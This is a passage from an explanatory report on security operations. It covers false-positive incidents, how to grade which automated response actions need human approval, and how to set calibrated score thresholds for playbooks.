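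Finding the cause also took time. Office 365 for IT Pros found nothing about the problem on Microsoft's service health page, and TechRadar reports that Microsoft support told one customer it was a regional outage. Office 365 for IT Pros considered the timing partly lucky, because administrators could fix accounts over the holiday weekend. At a company with nobody on duty, a locked-out employee might have had to wait until the weekend ended.

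Blocking rules can do similar harm when a model fails to produce a valid score. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Website owners write rules that block requests based on that score. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions duplicated rows in the file that lists the model's inputs, and the file grew past a fixed size limit. According to the incident-management company ilert, newer parts of the network returned errors, while older parts kept running but gave a bot score of zero, so website owners who enforced rules on bot scores got false positives.

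Nobody had retrained the model or changed those rules. The zero meant that no score was available, but rules that block low scores handled it like a confident verdict. A smaller fault followed two weeks later. IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2025) reproduces a 3 December notice that an incorrect score of 1 might increase blocked traffic. Cloudflare had a fix in place within about ten minutes, though the notice doesn't give the cause.

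### Blocked links with no published cause

On 2 September 2026, Microsoft's software blocked links to ordinary Google searches in email and in Teams, Microsoft's chat application. TechSpot (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed an "inaccurate" classification and was reviewing how it rates the reputation of links. Microsoft's wording does not make clear whether a model or a rule produced the classification.

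The timing is also unclear. TechSpot says the incident, numbered MO1465962, lasted roughly seven and a half hours and ended at 10:17 UTC on 2 September. But ThreatCluster, which carries a report from the news site BleepingComputer, says Microsoft first acknowledged the problem at 10:30 that day and was still investigating. OffSeq's *Microsoft Defender flags legitimate Google search links as malicious* (2026) dates the fix to 3 September. The incident may therefore have lasted longer than seven and a half hours.

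For a SOC, the more important detail is that Microsoft warned administrators they might see alerts about the wrongly flagged links in Sentinel. If a customer had a playbook that reset the password of anyone who clicked a malicious link, it would have run on these alerts and reset the passwords of people who had clicked safe links.

A very similar incident had happened a year earlier. In September 2025, Microsoft told customers in *MO1148487* that its software was blocking safe links in Exchange Online and Teams, and that administrators might receive alerts that users had clicked malicious links. IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft 365* (2025) lists the incident as lasting five days. Microsoft attributed it to its anti-spam detection systems, according to Cyber Security News (2025).

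Tessian's *Legitimate emails being marked as phish in Adaptive Email Security* (2025) reports that the company's email filter flagged safe links and quarantined messages in February 2025. Customers could ask Tessian to release everything from the affected period or release messages themselves, but the self-release function worked only intermittently because the error had increased the load on Tessian's systems.

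### Actions that hit the wrong target

The cases so far all began with a wrong verdict, but software or staff can also act on the wrong target after a reasonable verdict.

On 6 February 2025, a Cloudflare employee was handling a complaint about a phishing site that used R2, the company's file-storage service. The employee disabled the gateway through which every customer reaches R2, when they should have disabled only one customer's storage. Cloudflare (2025) reports that R2 was unavailable for 59 minutes and that services depending on it, including video streaming and image hosting, also failed.

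Cloudflare attributes the outage to human error and insufficient validation safeguards. In a statement quoted by SC Media, it blames system-level controls "first and foremost" and mentions operator training second. That order seems right, because the tool let someone switch off a whole production service during routine work. The person was reviewing a single complaint, and few alerts get more human attention than that. *Cloudflare Incident on February 6, 2025* (Hasnain, 2025) notes a detail from the company's timeline that made the repair harder: the internal tool for re-enabling the gateway was down because it relied on R2.

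The closest case to a failed playbook occurred on 28 July 2026 at KnowBe4, which sells security training and email protection. Its PhishRIP feature lets a customer's administrators search every inbox in their organisation for copies of a phishing message and quarantine them. KnowBe4's *Unexpected Emails being quarantined by PhishRIP* (2026) explains that an update was meant to let a search use only the sender's domain, such as example.com, if the sender's address was invalid. An older check still required an @ sign in that field. When a search specified only a domain, this check conflicted with the update, and the software dropped the sender condition and quarantined every message that matched the remaining conditions.

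An approval step before the search might not have helped, because an administrator would have seen a sensible request to quarantine messages from one domain. The software changed the request's scope afterwards.

KnowBe4 stopped the error 40 minutes after detecting it but took more than seven hours to restore the messages, according to its published timeline. Automated monitoring detected the unusual searches at 19:36 UTC, and engineers had fully withdrawn the update by 20:16. They chose not to halt searches already under way because that would have interrupted legitimate security work for every customer. Restoration ran from 20:39 until 03:49 the next morning.

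Restoration was slow because the quarantine also held real phishing emails, which a single bulk command would have put back into people's inboxes. Staff checked each account and search and got the customer's approval before restoring anything. They finished the cases that customers had reported to support. It is unclear from the published write-up whether anyone restored messages that customers never noticed were missing.

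### The cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Action | Duration | Reversal | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe links, April 2025 | Legitimate messages resembled spam | Marked messages as spam, raised alerts | 50 hours, or 4.5 by another record | Microsoft reprocessed the links | Model |
| Gmail messages, April to May 2025 | Model misjudged messages from Gmail | Quarantined messages | About 6 days | Return to the previous model | Model |
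| Entra lockouts, April 2025 | False leaked-credential alerts | Blocked logins | 5 hours of alerts; lockouts until cleared | Mark user safe or reset password | Input |
| Exchange URL rule, February 2026 | Updated phishing rule | Quarantined messages | 7.5 days | Microsoft unblocked links and released messages | Rule |
| DigiCert certificates, April to May 2026 | New malware detection | Removed two root certificates | Fix available within 4 days | New Defender definitions | Signature |
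| Google search links, September 2026 | Inaccurate link classification | Blocked links, raised alerts | 7.5 hours, possibly longer | Microsoft corrected the classification | Not disclosed |
| KnowBe4, July 2026 | Update dropped a search condition | Quarantined messages | 40 minutes from detection | Code withdrawn; messages restored by hand in 7 hours | Action software |
| Cloudflare R2, February 2025 | Phishing complaint | Employee disabled a whole service | 59 minutes | Staff re-enabled the service after their usual tool failed | Human and tool design |

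Two model errors among eight cases don't show whether models fail less often than rules, because nobody has published how many verdicts each kind of system gives. Microsoft also didn't disclose how many customers or messages most of its incidents affected. Microsoft appears so often in these cases partly because it has many customers and publishes numbered notices.

In nearly all of these eight cases, the provider had built the automated action into its own product. In the Entra case, customers' policies turned false alerts into lockouts, but none of the eight was a failure of a SOAR playbook that an organisation wrote for itself. Such failures are much less likely to become public, because a company whose playbook disables fifty accounts by mistake has little reason to tell anyone beyond the affected employees.

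The cases are also all of one type: something legitimate stopped working, and people noticed. None of them is a wrong automatic closure.

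## Deciding which actions may run without approval

A SOC can decide in advance which actions its playbooks may run without approval by comparing how much harm each would do if run by mistake. Quarantining the wrong email delays one message, but a Cloudflare employee who disabled R2 by mistake cut off every customer who used it.

Badlani and Bansal recommend sorting actions by how hard they would be to undo, whatever the severity of the alert. They would let software look up threat information and search logs, but have a person decide whether to revoke a privileged account's credentials, isolate a production server or delete data. This is a sensible start, but the decision should also depend on how much disruption an action could cause before it is undone. A domain controller, for example, checks passwords on a Windows network. An analyst may be able to reconnect an isolated one with a single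 command, but until then an entire office may be unable to log in. The decision should also depend on what an attacker could do while the SOC waits for approval.

### Four questions about each action

For every action that a playbook could take, the SOC should ask:

1. How much harm does the action do if the verdict is wrong?
2. How many people or systems does it reach?
3. How quickly and completely can someone undo it?
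4. What does the organisation lose by waiting for a person?

The answers need to be specific, because the harm from isolating a computer depends on which computer it is and when it goes offline. A warehouse manager, for example, can say what happens if the dispatch computer goes offline at noon on a Thursday.

Reach should include everything that one alert can set off. In playbooks from the security vendor Trend Micro, an alert that names several suspicious files or addresses can start a separate response for each, and these may run at the same time. The SOC can estimate the time to undo an action more accurately from a rehearsal than from a brochure, and it should add the time it would take anyone to notice the mistake. The harm from waiting for approval depends on when the alert arrives. Somebody might approve a response to the accountant's login within ten minutes on a Tuesday morning,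 but an alert at 02:10 on a Saturday could wait almost 54 hours.

If a wrong action could injure someone or destroy something that can't be restored, a person should decide whether to take it, however harmful the delay. For everything else, the SOC weighs the likely harm of a wrong action against the likely harm of a late one. If neither would do much harm, the action should run without approval, because every approval request takes up an analyst's time.

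The decision is hard when both harms are large. It often helps to split the response, with the playbook taking a milder action immediately and a person deciding on the harsher one. Trend Micro, for example, offers three actions on a user's account. A forced sign-out ends every session, but the user can sign straight back in. A forced password reset also requires a new password at the next sign-in, and disabling the account prevents new sign-ins.

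Milder actions usually do less to stop an attacker. An attacker who has the accountant's password can sign back in after a forced sign-out. After a forced reset, the attacker might even choose the new password, unless the service requires a second proof of identity.

### From recommending to acting alone

There are four levels of human involvement. The system can recommend an action and leave the rest to an analyst, act after someone approves, act while a person has the chance to stop it, or act and report afterwards. The chance to stop an action is usually a countdown before it starts or a pause between machines, and it has to be long enough for a person to intervene. For example, if a playbook isolates 3,000 workstations in five minutes, nobody has a real chance to stop it, even with a stop button on the screen.

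If nobody answers, an action that needs approval does not run, but an action on a countdown runs when the time is up. Trend Micro's approval requests expire after 24 hours, so a request sent at 02:10 on Saturday lapses almost 30 hours before an analyst arrives at 08:00 on Monday. The lapse avoids an unnecessary action if the alert was false, but it can leave a real attack running all weekend.

The grade can also change with the time of day. Trend Micro lets customers limit automatic runs to chosen days and hours. A SOC could let a playbook run automatically at night and have analysts start it by hand during the day, when a delay does less harm.

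The table below applies the four questions to eight actions at an ordinary company with office computers. The grades are judgements, not measurements, and assume that the alert has already reached the score the SOC requires for that action.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Reach | Undoing it | Loss from waiting | Starting grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Usually none | One case | Nothing to undo, unless a file leaves the company | Slower investigation | Act and report |
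| Quarantine one email | Late message | One recipient | Seconds | Recipient may open it | Act and report |
| End a session | User signs in again, may lose unsaved work | One user | User does it | Attacker keeps working | Act and report |
| Isolate a workstation | One person can't work | Usually one user | Minutes, if the management link works | Malware may spread | Act, with a chance to stop further isolations |
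| Disable an administrator | Maintenance and repairs stop | Everyone who relies on that administrator | Minutes, if another administrator is available | Attacker may take over the network | Act after approval, with a short deadline |
| Isolate a domain controller | Logins may fail | A whole site or company | Minutes to reconnect; lost work stays lost | Attacker may steal every password | Act after approval |
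| Block an address range | Customers or staff lose access | Possibly thousands, often unknown | Seconds; lost orders stay lost | Attack traffic continues | Act after approval |
| Delete files | Permanent loss if there is no backup | Everyone who uses the files | Only from a backup | Little, if quarantine works | Recommend only |

Some ways of gathering evidence can do permanent harm. Badlani and Bansal describe looking up threat information about an alert as instantly reversible, which is true of a search in the company's own logs. But sending a file to an outside analysis service can expose it permanently, as the Adobe incident showed. A playbook that sends files outside the company should therefore get a stricter grade than one that only reads logs.

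The administrator account is the hardest case in the table because an attacker can do more damage with it than with almost any other, but the real administrator may be the person who has to repair everything. A reasonable compromise is for the playbook to end the administrator's sessions immediately and ask for approval to disable the account. If nobody answers within, say, ten minutes, the playbook disables it, provided another working administrator account remains.

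Deciding whether to delete files without approval is easier. Quarantine already stops a malicious file from running, so waiting a day to delete it does almost no harm. The same is true of email, which Trend Micro can either delete or quarantine. Blocking the one offending address for an hour is likewise a milder substitute for blocking an address range.

### The trusted-autonomy framework

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more formal scheme, with five levels of autonomy inspired by those for self-driving cars. At level 0, analysts do everything by hand. At level 1, AI scores alerts and recommends actions. At level 2, it prepares responses and waits for approval before carrying out critical ones. At level 3, it carries out defined tasks alone while analysts supervise and handle exceptions. At level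 4, people mainly audit its work. Levels 1 to 4 correspond roughly to the four grades above.

In the example of level 2, a playbook isolates ordinary computers as soon as it detects malware, but waits for an analyst before isolating critical servers or privileged accounts. One playbook therefore combines two grades, and which one applies depends on the asset.

They also give a formula for autonomy:

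$$A = 1 - (\lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 R)(1 - T)$$

$A$ is autonomy, $C$ is the complexity of the task, $R$ is its risk, and $T$ is the trust the system has earned. All four range from 0 to 1, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. Trust is a weighted average of the system's explainability, past performance and certainty.

The formula works poorly for rare, dangerous actions. With complete trust, autonomy is complete whatever the risk. If the two weights add up to 1, the first bracket can't exceed 1, so autonomy can never be lower than trust. (If they add up to more than 1, which the definition allows, autonomy can be negative.) For example, isolating a domain controller might have a complexity of 0.2 and the maximum risk of 1. With trust of 0.8 and equal weights of 0.5, autonomy is $1 - 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.88$, just short of the 0.9 at which level 4 begins.

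A SOC could avoid some of this by scoring trust separately for each kind of action, since a good record on phishing emails is weak evidence of reliability on domain controllers. But even an excellent record doesn't make a mistake on a domain controller less harmful. The formula also has no separate term for the harm caused by waiting or the difficulty of undoing an action, so the written examples are a better guide.

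Mohsin and colleagues tried the framework in attack exercises at a simulated port with 55 virtual machines. The attackers tried to falsify depth readings for ships, sabotage a conveyor belt for iron ore and disrupt the operation of an autonomous train. The defenders had an assistant called CyberAlly, built on an OpenAI language model. They checked all its output at first and gave it more authority as they came to trust it. False positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes.

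These are before-and-after figures, and the paper describes no control group, so practice alone may explain the defenders' improvement. The team had also trained CyberAlly on data from five exercises of this kind, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar network. The paper calls misclassifications rare but doesn't count them, though it mentions that analysts reversed unintended blocks. The team didn't compare graded autonomy with any other arrangement, so the results are not evidence that the levels themselves helped.

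In the train exercise, CyberAlly detected abnormal commands to the speed-control and unloading equipment, and it isolated industrial controllers. The paper doesn't report how isolating them affected the train, which would be the main question on a real railway.

### The same action on three machines

A playbook can reasonably isolate an accountant's laptop without approval when an alert indicates malware on it. The accountant loses a few hours of work at most and can borrow another machine, and an analyst can release the laptop remotely. If the SOC waits, the malware may spread.

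Now suppose the same alert concerns a patient monitor that sends alarms to a nurses' station. The command is identical, but isolating the monitor may stop the alarms from reaching the station. An analyst can restore the connection in a minute but can't undo any harm the patient suffered in the meantime. The analyst also can't judge this risk from a security console, so the approval has to involve someone on the ward, who can send a nurse to the bedside first.

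Leaving an infected monitor connected is also dangerous, because the malware may spread to other monitors. The hospital could prepare a narrower block that stops all of the monitor's traffic except its alarms. If the hospital and the manufacturer have tested that block, a playbook might apply it immediately and let a person decide whether to isolate the monitor fully.

Industrial controllers are a form of operational technology (OT), computers that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight partner agencies, advises plants to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. According to the same document, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.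 It also calls for a way to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

The principles cover AI in OT generally, so applying them to response playbooks is a small inference. A playbook that isolates a controller based on a classifier's output may change how a physical process runs. The phrase "human in the loop" needs a precise definition. Mohsin and colleagues use it for level 3, where analysts mostly supervise. A plant should specify whether the playbook acts if nobody answers the approval request.

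CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes OT's tolerance for disruption as extremely low, whereas an office network can often accept some downtime. Even gathering evidence may need approval in OT, because an active scan, unlike passive monitoring, can knock an old device offline.

Better engineering can change the grade. The same guide recommends dividing a plant's network into zones that can keep running without outside connections. If a plant has built and tested such zones, a playbook could cut the link to the office network automatically and stop an attacker from crossing over. An engineer would still decide what to do about the controllers inside.

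### Who takes part in the sorting

A security team can estimate what an attacker would do during a delay, but it often doesn't know what a particular server is for. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says a SOAR project may need security staff to identify which parts of the response to automate, platform engineers to design the automation, developers to work out how it would affect software built in-house, and legal or compliance staff to assess the regulatory consequences.

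The Centre also asks for an accountable "System Owner", but this person owns the SIEM or SOAR platform, so the separate owner of the warehouse's dispatch system has to take part too. For OT, CISA's 2026 guide does name the owners of the affected equipment, such as plant managers, along with operators and engineers. A hospital would also include clinicians.

Legal staff are most useful for reviewing actions that destroy or expose information. They can say whether deleting a file would destroy evidence or a record that the company must keep, and whether sending an employee's document to an outside service would breach a privacy law or a customer's contract.

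These people will disagree, because system owners tend to want approval for anything that touches their system, while security staff want to act before the attacker does. CISA's 2026 guide recommends that organisations set acceptable levels of risk and agree on escalation procedures for security controls that could affect availability or safety. Someone senior therefore has to settle the disagreement in advance. A fair condition is that an owner who insists on an approval step also provides someone to answer approval requests at night.

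The group should list the actions in the SOC's own playbooks and those that products take by default, such as Microsoft's automatic attack disruption. It also has to meet again when systems change, because a new way of reissuing credentials or a retired backup server can change which actions may run without approval.

### When the asset inventory is wrong

A playbook usually determines the grade by looking up the machine in an asset inventory, which should list each system's function and owner. If the inventory labels a patient monitor as an office computer, the playbook isolates it without approval, however carefully the grades were defined.

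Inventories are hard to keep complete. CISA's 2026 guide warns that automated tools may produce only partial results, particularly on highly segmented or disconnected networks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells security teams to keep track of machines that others add or retire. A label can also become wrong when a machine's use changes, for instance when an old desktop starts running the weekly payroll transfer.

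Whether a playbook isolates an unlabelled machine depends on how an engineer words the condition. Trend Micro's conditions can test a machine's criticality, group or custom tags, using "is" or "is not". Its documentation defines "is not" as true when none of the listed values match. If an engineer writes "if the tag is not *medical*, isolate", then by that definition the playbook isolates a new patient monitor that nobody has tagged. With "if the tag is *office laptop*, isolate", the monitor stays connected until a person looks at it.

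Listing the machines that a playbook may isolate is safer than listing the machines it must leave alone. The drawback is that isolating an infected machine without a label has to wait for approval, and an unlabelled machine may belong to the attacker. A SOC can reduce the delay by sending alerts about unlabelled machines straight to whoever is on duty.

Inventory errors are most dangerous when a model error repeats across machines. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong at the company with 3,000 workstations, so that 30 machines labeled as workstations do something more important. If a classifier wrongly flags 30 machines at random each day, on most days none of them will be mislabeled, but a bad update that flags every workstation will flag all 30 mislabeled machines at once. A check of recent network traffic would catch some of them, because a machine that hundreds of other computers connect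 to is probably a server. The playbook should require approval before isolating such a machine.

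## Setting the score at which a playbook may act

A playbook needs a threshold score even for actions that don't require approval. In the accountant's case, the threshold was 0.9 and the alert scored 0.93, but 0.9 was an arbitrary choice. To choose a better threshold, the SOC has to know how often alerts with a given score turn out to be attacks, and how the harm of a wrong action compares with the harm of a late one.

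### A one-in-a-million false-positive rate

Suppose a developer improves the classifier from the first section, which had a precision of about 0.9%, so that it has 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among 100,000 events, 10 of them malicious, it now detects about 10 attacks and raises about 100 false alarms. Precision rises to about 9%, almost entirely because of the lower false-positive rate, since the higher recall adds only one detected attack.

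For 99% precision at the same base rate, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about one in a million. A developer who sees no false alarms among 3 million benign events can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, assuming independent errors. Collecting that many events takes a month at 100,000 a day, and the test has to start again after any change to the model.

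Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 has a precision of only 66%. If it catches 70% of intrusions, precision falls only to 58%, so the false-positive rate matters far more than recall. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that everyone would start to ignore them.

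He based his estimate of people's patience on research on power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security. He thought most operators would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false. A playbook keeps acting on alarms no matter how many have been false.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that gave far more false positives than its developers expected, which they later traced to the base rate. They advise against tightening the model much further, because analysts can sift out false alarms but can't investigate an attack that the model never flagged. This advice works when analysts review the alerts, but not when a playbook isolates computers automatically. The same classifier can serve both uses, with a low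 threshold for showing an alert to an analyst and a much higher one for letting the playbook act.

Precision from a test set can also be very misleading. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall, but warns that both can mislead if the test data contain an inflated share of attacks. In *When "Benign" Is Unverified*, Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that judges snapshots of a Windows computer's memory. Its precision was 69% on a collection in which 61% of the snapshots were labelled as malware. If only 1% of snapshots were malware, the same error rates would give a precision of 1.4%, or about 70 false alarms for each detection. The error rates come from only 41 snapshots, so the exact figures are uncertain.

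### Checking what a score means

A threshold based on harm is a probability, so the SOC can use it only if the classifier's scores are probabilities too. Often they aren't, and a score of 0.9 may mean only that the alert ranks above one scored 0.8. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of alerts scored 0.9 are malicious.

To check calibration, the SOC collects alerts that somebody has since investigated properly, groups them by score, and counts the attacks in each group. If 200 alerts scored around 0.9 and only 120 were attacks, a score around 0.9 corresponds to about a 60% chance of an attack. A reliability diagram plots the share of attacks in each group against the group's average score, and a calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal.

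Two numbers summarise the result. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the score and the frequency of attacks, weighted by the number of alerts in each group. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each alert's score and the outcome, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign event. Lower is better for both. Answering 0.5 every time gives a Brier score of 0.25, so a model with a higher Brier score is worse than no model. Chudasama and colleagues got 0.496, with a calibration error of 0.505, after trying to calibrate their classifier. They used the same eight snapshots to calibrate the scores and to check them, and they report the figures as evidence that calibration failed, not as a measurement of how badly it failed.

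A model can have a low overall calibration error and still be badly calibrated at the scores where a playbook acts. Suppose that 99,900 of 100,000 alerts correctly score near zero, and the other 100 score 0.95 although only half of them are attacks. The expected calibration error is below 0.001, but a playbook with a threshold of 0.9 would be wrong half the times it acted. The SOC should therefore check calibration in the range of scores where the playbook acts. This check needs many alerts in that range, since one error in 100 is still compatible with a true error rate above 5%.

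The people who judge these alerts shouldn't see the classifier's score until they have decided. Otherwise some will defer to it, and the check will partly compare the classifier with itself.

An engineer can often correct the scores without retraining the model. One method fits an S-shaped curve that converts each raw score into a probability. Another, isotonic regression, fits a staircase that never goes down, which is more flexible but generally needs more data. Either correction holds only for the mix of alerts on which the engineer fitted it. When the base rate changes from $b$ to $b'$, and attacks and benign events otherwise look the same as before, the odds that an alert is malicious change as follows:

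$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Suppose a vendor calibrates a classifier on data that are half malicious, so that an event scored 0.9 has a 90% chance of being malicious. If the SOC runs the classifier on events of which one in 10,000 is malicious, an alert with the same score has about a 0.09% chance of being an attack. Someone who sets the threshold at 0.9 because it sounds cautious would get almost nothing but false alarms.

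### The UNSW-NB15 simulation

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) tested thresholds that reflect the harm of each mistake. It used UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled network traffic, and treated each record as an alert that an analyst could escalate for investigation or close. The scores came from two ordinary models, a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

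The penalty was 10 points for a missed attack and 1 point for a false alarm. If an alert is malicious with probability $p$, closing it has an expected penalty of $10p$ and escalating it has an expected penalty of $1-p$. The two are equal at $p = 1/11$, or about 0.0909, so escalating has the lower expected penalty when $p$ is above that value.

The simulation compared three displays. The baseline showed only the model's label, and the simulated analyst escalated alerts scoring 0.5 or more. The second showed uncalibrated confidence, and Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that analysts would escalate only at 0.7 or more. The third showed a calibrated probability, a level of uncertainty, and a recommendation based on the 0.0909 threshold.

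| Model | Display | Threshold | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | Label only | 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw confidence | 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Cost-based advice | 0.0909 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Label only | 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Raw confidence | 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
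| Random forest | Cost-based advice | 0.0909 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The third display cut the cost to about a sixth of the baseline with logistic regression and a fifteenth with the random forest. But each simulated analyst was a fixed rule, and no person looked at the displays. The experiment therefore compared thresholds and calibration, and its results provide little evidence about how real analysts respond to a confidence score. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a study with 40 people but left it for future work, citing limited resources and the need for ethical review.

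The paper attributes part of the improvement to a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts even when they fall below the threshold. That rule can't have changed any result, because it covers only alerts with probabilities from 0.45 to 0.55, which are already far above the 0.0909 threshold. The lower threshold probably accounts for most of the gain. The 0.7 threshold wasn't always harmful, since its cost with the random forest was slightly lower than the baseline's.

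The benchmark also contains a far higher proportion of attacks than a real stream of events. Logistic regression missed 32,490 attacks at the 0.7 threshold, and if one event in 10,000 were an attack, a SOC would need to process about 325 million events to see that many attacks. A threshold of 0.0909 may still be right for escalating an alert to a person if missed attacks are ten times as harmful as false alarms. That doesn't mean a playbook should isolate a computer at that score, because isolation has different consequences and the SOC can also ask somebody first.

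### Acting now or asking first

Let $p$ be the calibrated probability that an alert is malicious. Let $D$ be the harm from a wrong action and $W$ the extra loss from a real attack while the playbook waits for an analyst's answer. Let $r$, which stood for recall earlier, now be the cost of each review. Suppose at first that the analyst is always right.

If the playbook acts immediately, it does harm only if the alert is false, so the expected loss is $D(1-p)$. If it asks, the SOC pays for the review every time and suffers the extra loss only if the attack is real, so the expected loss is $r + Wp$. Acting is better when

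$$D(1-p) < r + Wp$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{D-r}{D+W}$$

The costs in this table are invented, with $r = 50$ throughout.

| Machine | Harm of a wrong action, $D$ | Extra loss while waiting, $W$ | Act above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workstation | 200 | 5,000 | 0.03 |
| Server | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0.80 |
| Domain controller | 500,000 | 50,000 | 0.91 |

The threshold therefore can't be the same for every action. An alert with a probability of 0.85 would justify isolating the server but not the domain controller, although an attacker on the domain controller does ten times as much damage while the SOC waits. The review cost makes almost no difference for either machine.

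The length of the wait strongly affects the threshold. If $W$ for the server is 5,000 on a weekday but 50,000 over a weekend when nobody is on duty, the threshold falls from 0.80 on the weekday to about 0.29 over the weekend. A SOC that finds 0.29 too low can pay someone to answer at weekends, which lowers $W$ and raises the threshold.

The playbook can also close the alert, an option the formula leaves out. If $M$ is the loss from an attack that nobody stops, asking a person is better than closing the alert when $p$ exceeds $r/(M-W)$. For the workstation, where $M$ is 20,000, this threshold is about 0.003. The playbook would close alerts when $p$ is below 0.3%, ask about those between 0.3% and 3%, and isolate the machine above 3%.

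Real analysts make mistakes, and the simplest to add is approving an action on a false alarm. If the analyst wrongly approves a share $f$ of false alarms (here $f$ is not the false-positive rate), asking prevents only the remaining share of the harm, so $(1-f)D$ replaces $D$:

$$p > \frac{(1-f)D-r}{(1-f)D+W}$$

If the analyst approves half of all false alarms, the server's threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.66 and the domain controller's from 0.91 to 0.83. If the analyst approves every request, the approval step only adds delay, so the threshold drops below zero and the playbook should always act.

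When analysts approve actions carelessly, improving the approval step is usually better than letting the playbook isolate domain controllers more freely, because better review prevents wrong actions and a lower threshold allows more of them. Analysts also wrongly refuse some actions. If they refuse a share $g$ of actions against real attacks, $W$ becomes $(1-g)W + gM$, which lowers the threshold further. A SOC needs to measure both errors before it puts numbers into these formulas.

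### Why 3% is unsafe as a policy

When the probability of infection is exactly 3%, a playbook isolates about 32 healthy workstations for each infected one. The arithmetic is correct for one workstation with the costs above, but it treats every alert as a separate decision.

Errors often occur together, as they did with the invoicing add-in on 3,000 workstations. Suppose the add-in has a 3% chance of being malicious. If it is harmless on one machine, it is harmless on all of them, so there is a 97% chance that all 3,000 isolations are wrong. Isolating all the machines has an expected loss of 582,000, while asking first has an expected loss of about 450,000. Acting was slightly better for a single machine, but asking is better here because one review would settle every alert.

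This calculation still uses 200 as the harm of each wrong isolation. If 200 stands for four lost working hours, it is too low for a mass isolation. In the earlier example, releasing 3,000 machines by hand left the average employee offline for 21.8 hours. At the same harm per hour, $D$ becomes 1,090 and the threshold rises from 0.03 to 0.17.

When the threshold is low, a small calibration error can also make acting the worse choice. If the true probability behind a score of 0.03 is only 0.01, the expected loss from isolating the workstation is 198, about twice the expected loss of 100 from asking. Few SOCs could detect an error of two percentage points.

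Even a well-calibrated score can go out of date. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested ten Android malware classifiers, with several ways of measuring each one's confidence, on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Although the classifiers received 400 newly labelled apps every month, all of them lost between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points a month of F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Thirteen of the 16 confidence measures also became worse at separating wrong predictions from right ones.

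On three older datasets, however, performance mostly stayed level or improved. But on one of them, a classifier's F1 rose steadily while its confidence became less informative than chance, so a team tracking only F1 would have missed the problem. These results come from Android apps, and SOC alerts could drift at a quite different speed, but the same precaution probably applies. The team should repeat the calibration check at regular intervals and after every model update, and require a person's approval for the action again if the scores are no longer calibrated.

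The total number of interruptions matters as well. The improved classifier had a precision of about 9%, which is above the workstation's 3% threshold. If its 100,000 daily events come from the company's 3,000 workstations, the playbook would wrongly isolate about 100 machines a day, and the average employee would lose network access about once a month. By the formula, automatic isolation is still much the better choice, with an expected daily loss of 20,000 against 55,500 for asking for approval. But employees would soon find ways around the security software, or managers would order the SOC to switch the playbook off.

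A better policy starts from the number of wrong isolations the company will accept. If it accepts two a day, the SOC can use past alerts to find the lowest score that would have kept wrong isolations within that limit. It can then use that score or the formula's threshold, whichever is higher. This threshold doesn't prevent 3,000 wrong isolations in one day, so the playbook also needs a cap on total actions.

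### Microsoft's claim of 99% precision

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption can now isolate a workstation without approval. Microsoft says it acts only on a high-confidence verdict, "a threshold maintained at 99% precision". If that figure holds at a given company, it is far above the 0.03 needed to justify isolating a workstation under the invented costs. Even a true precision of 80% would be well above 0.03.

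The claim is more plausible than the one-in-a-million figure might suggest. Microsoft combines alerts from computers, email, accounts and cloud applications into incidents before deciding whether to act, rather than judging each log entry alone, which should greatly raise the base rate. If 10% of those incidents are real attacks, 99% precision with 99% recall requires a false-positive rate of about one in 900.

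A customer can't judge the claim without knowing which cases Microsoft counted. Microsoft says in its documentation that the figure is 99% or higher for containment actions and comes from real production data. Containment also includes disabling users and blocking devices' communication, and the documentation gives no separate figure for isolation. It also doesn't make clear whether each detector reaches 99% or only all of them combined. A combined figure could reach 99% even if a detector that rarely fires is often wrong.

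Error rates may differ just as much between customers. If Microsoft isolates 10,000 workstations across all its customers and 100 of the isolations are wrong, those 100 could all be at one company that uses an unusual administration tool.

Overall precision can also be high when verdicts near the threshold are less reliable. If 900 of 1,000 isolations have very high scores and are all correct, overall precision is 99% even if only 90 of the remaining 100 are correct. That 90% precision is ample for a workstation but, with the costs above, slightly too low for a domain controller.

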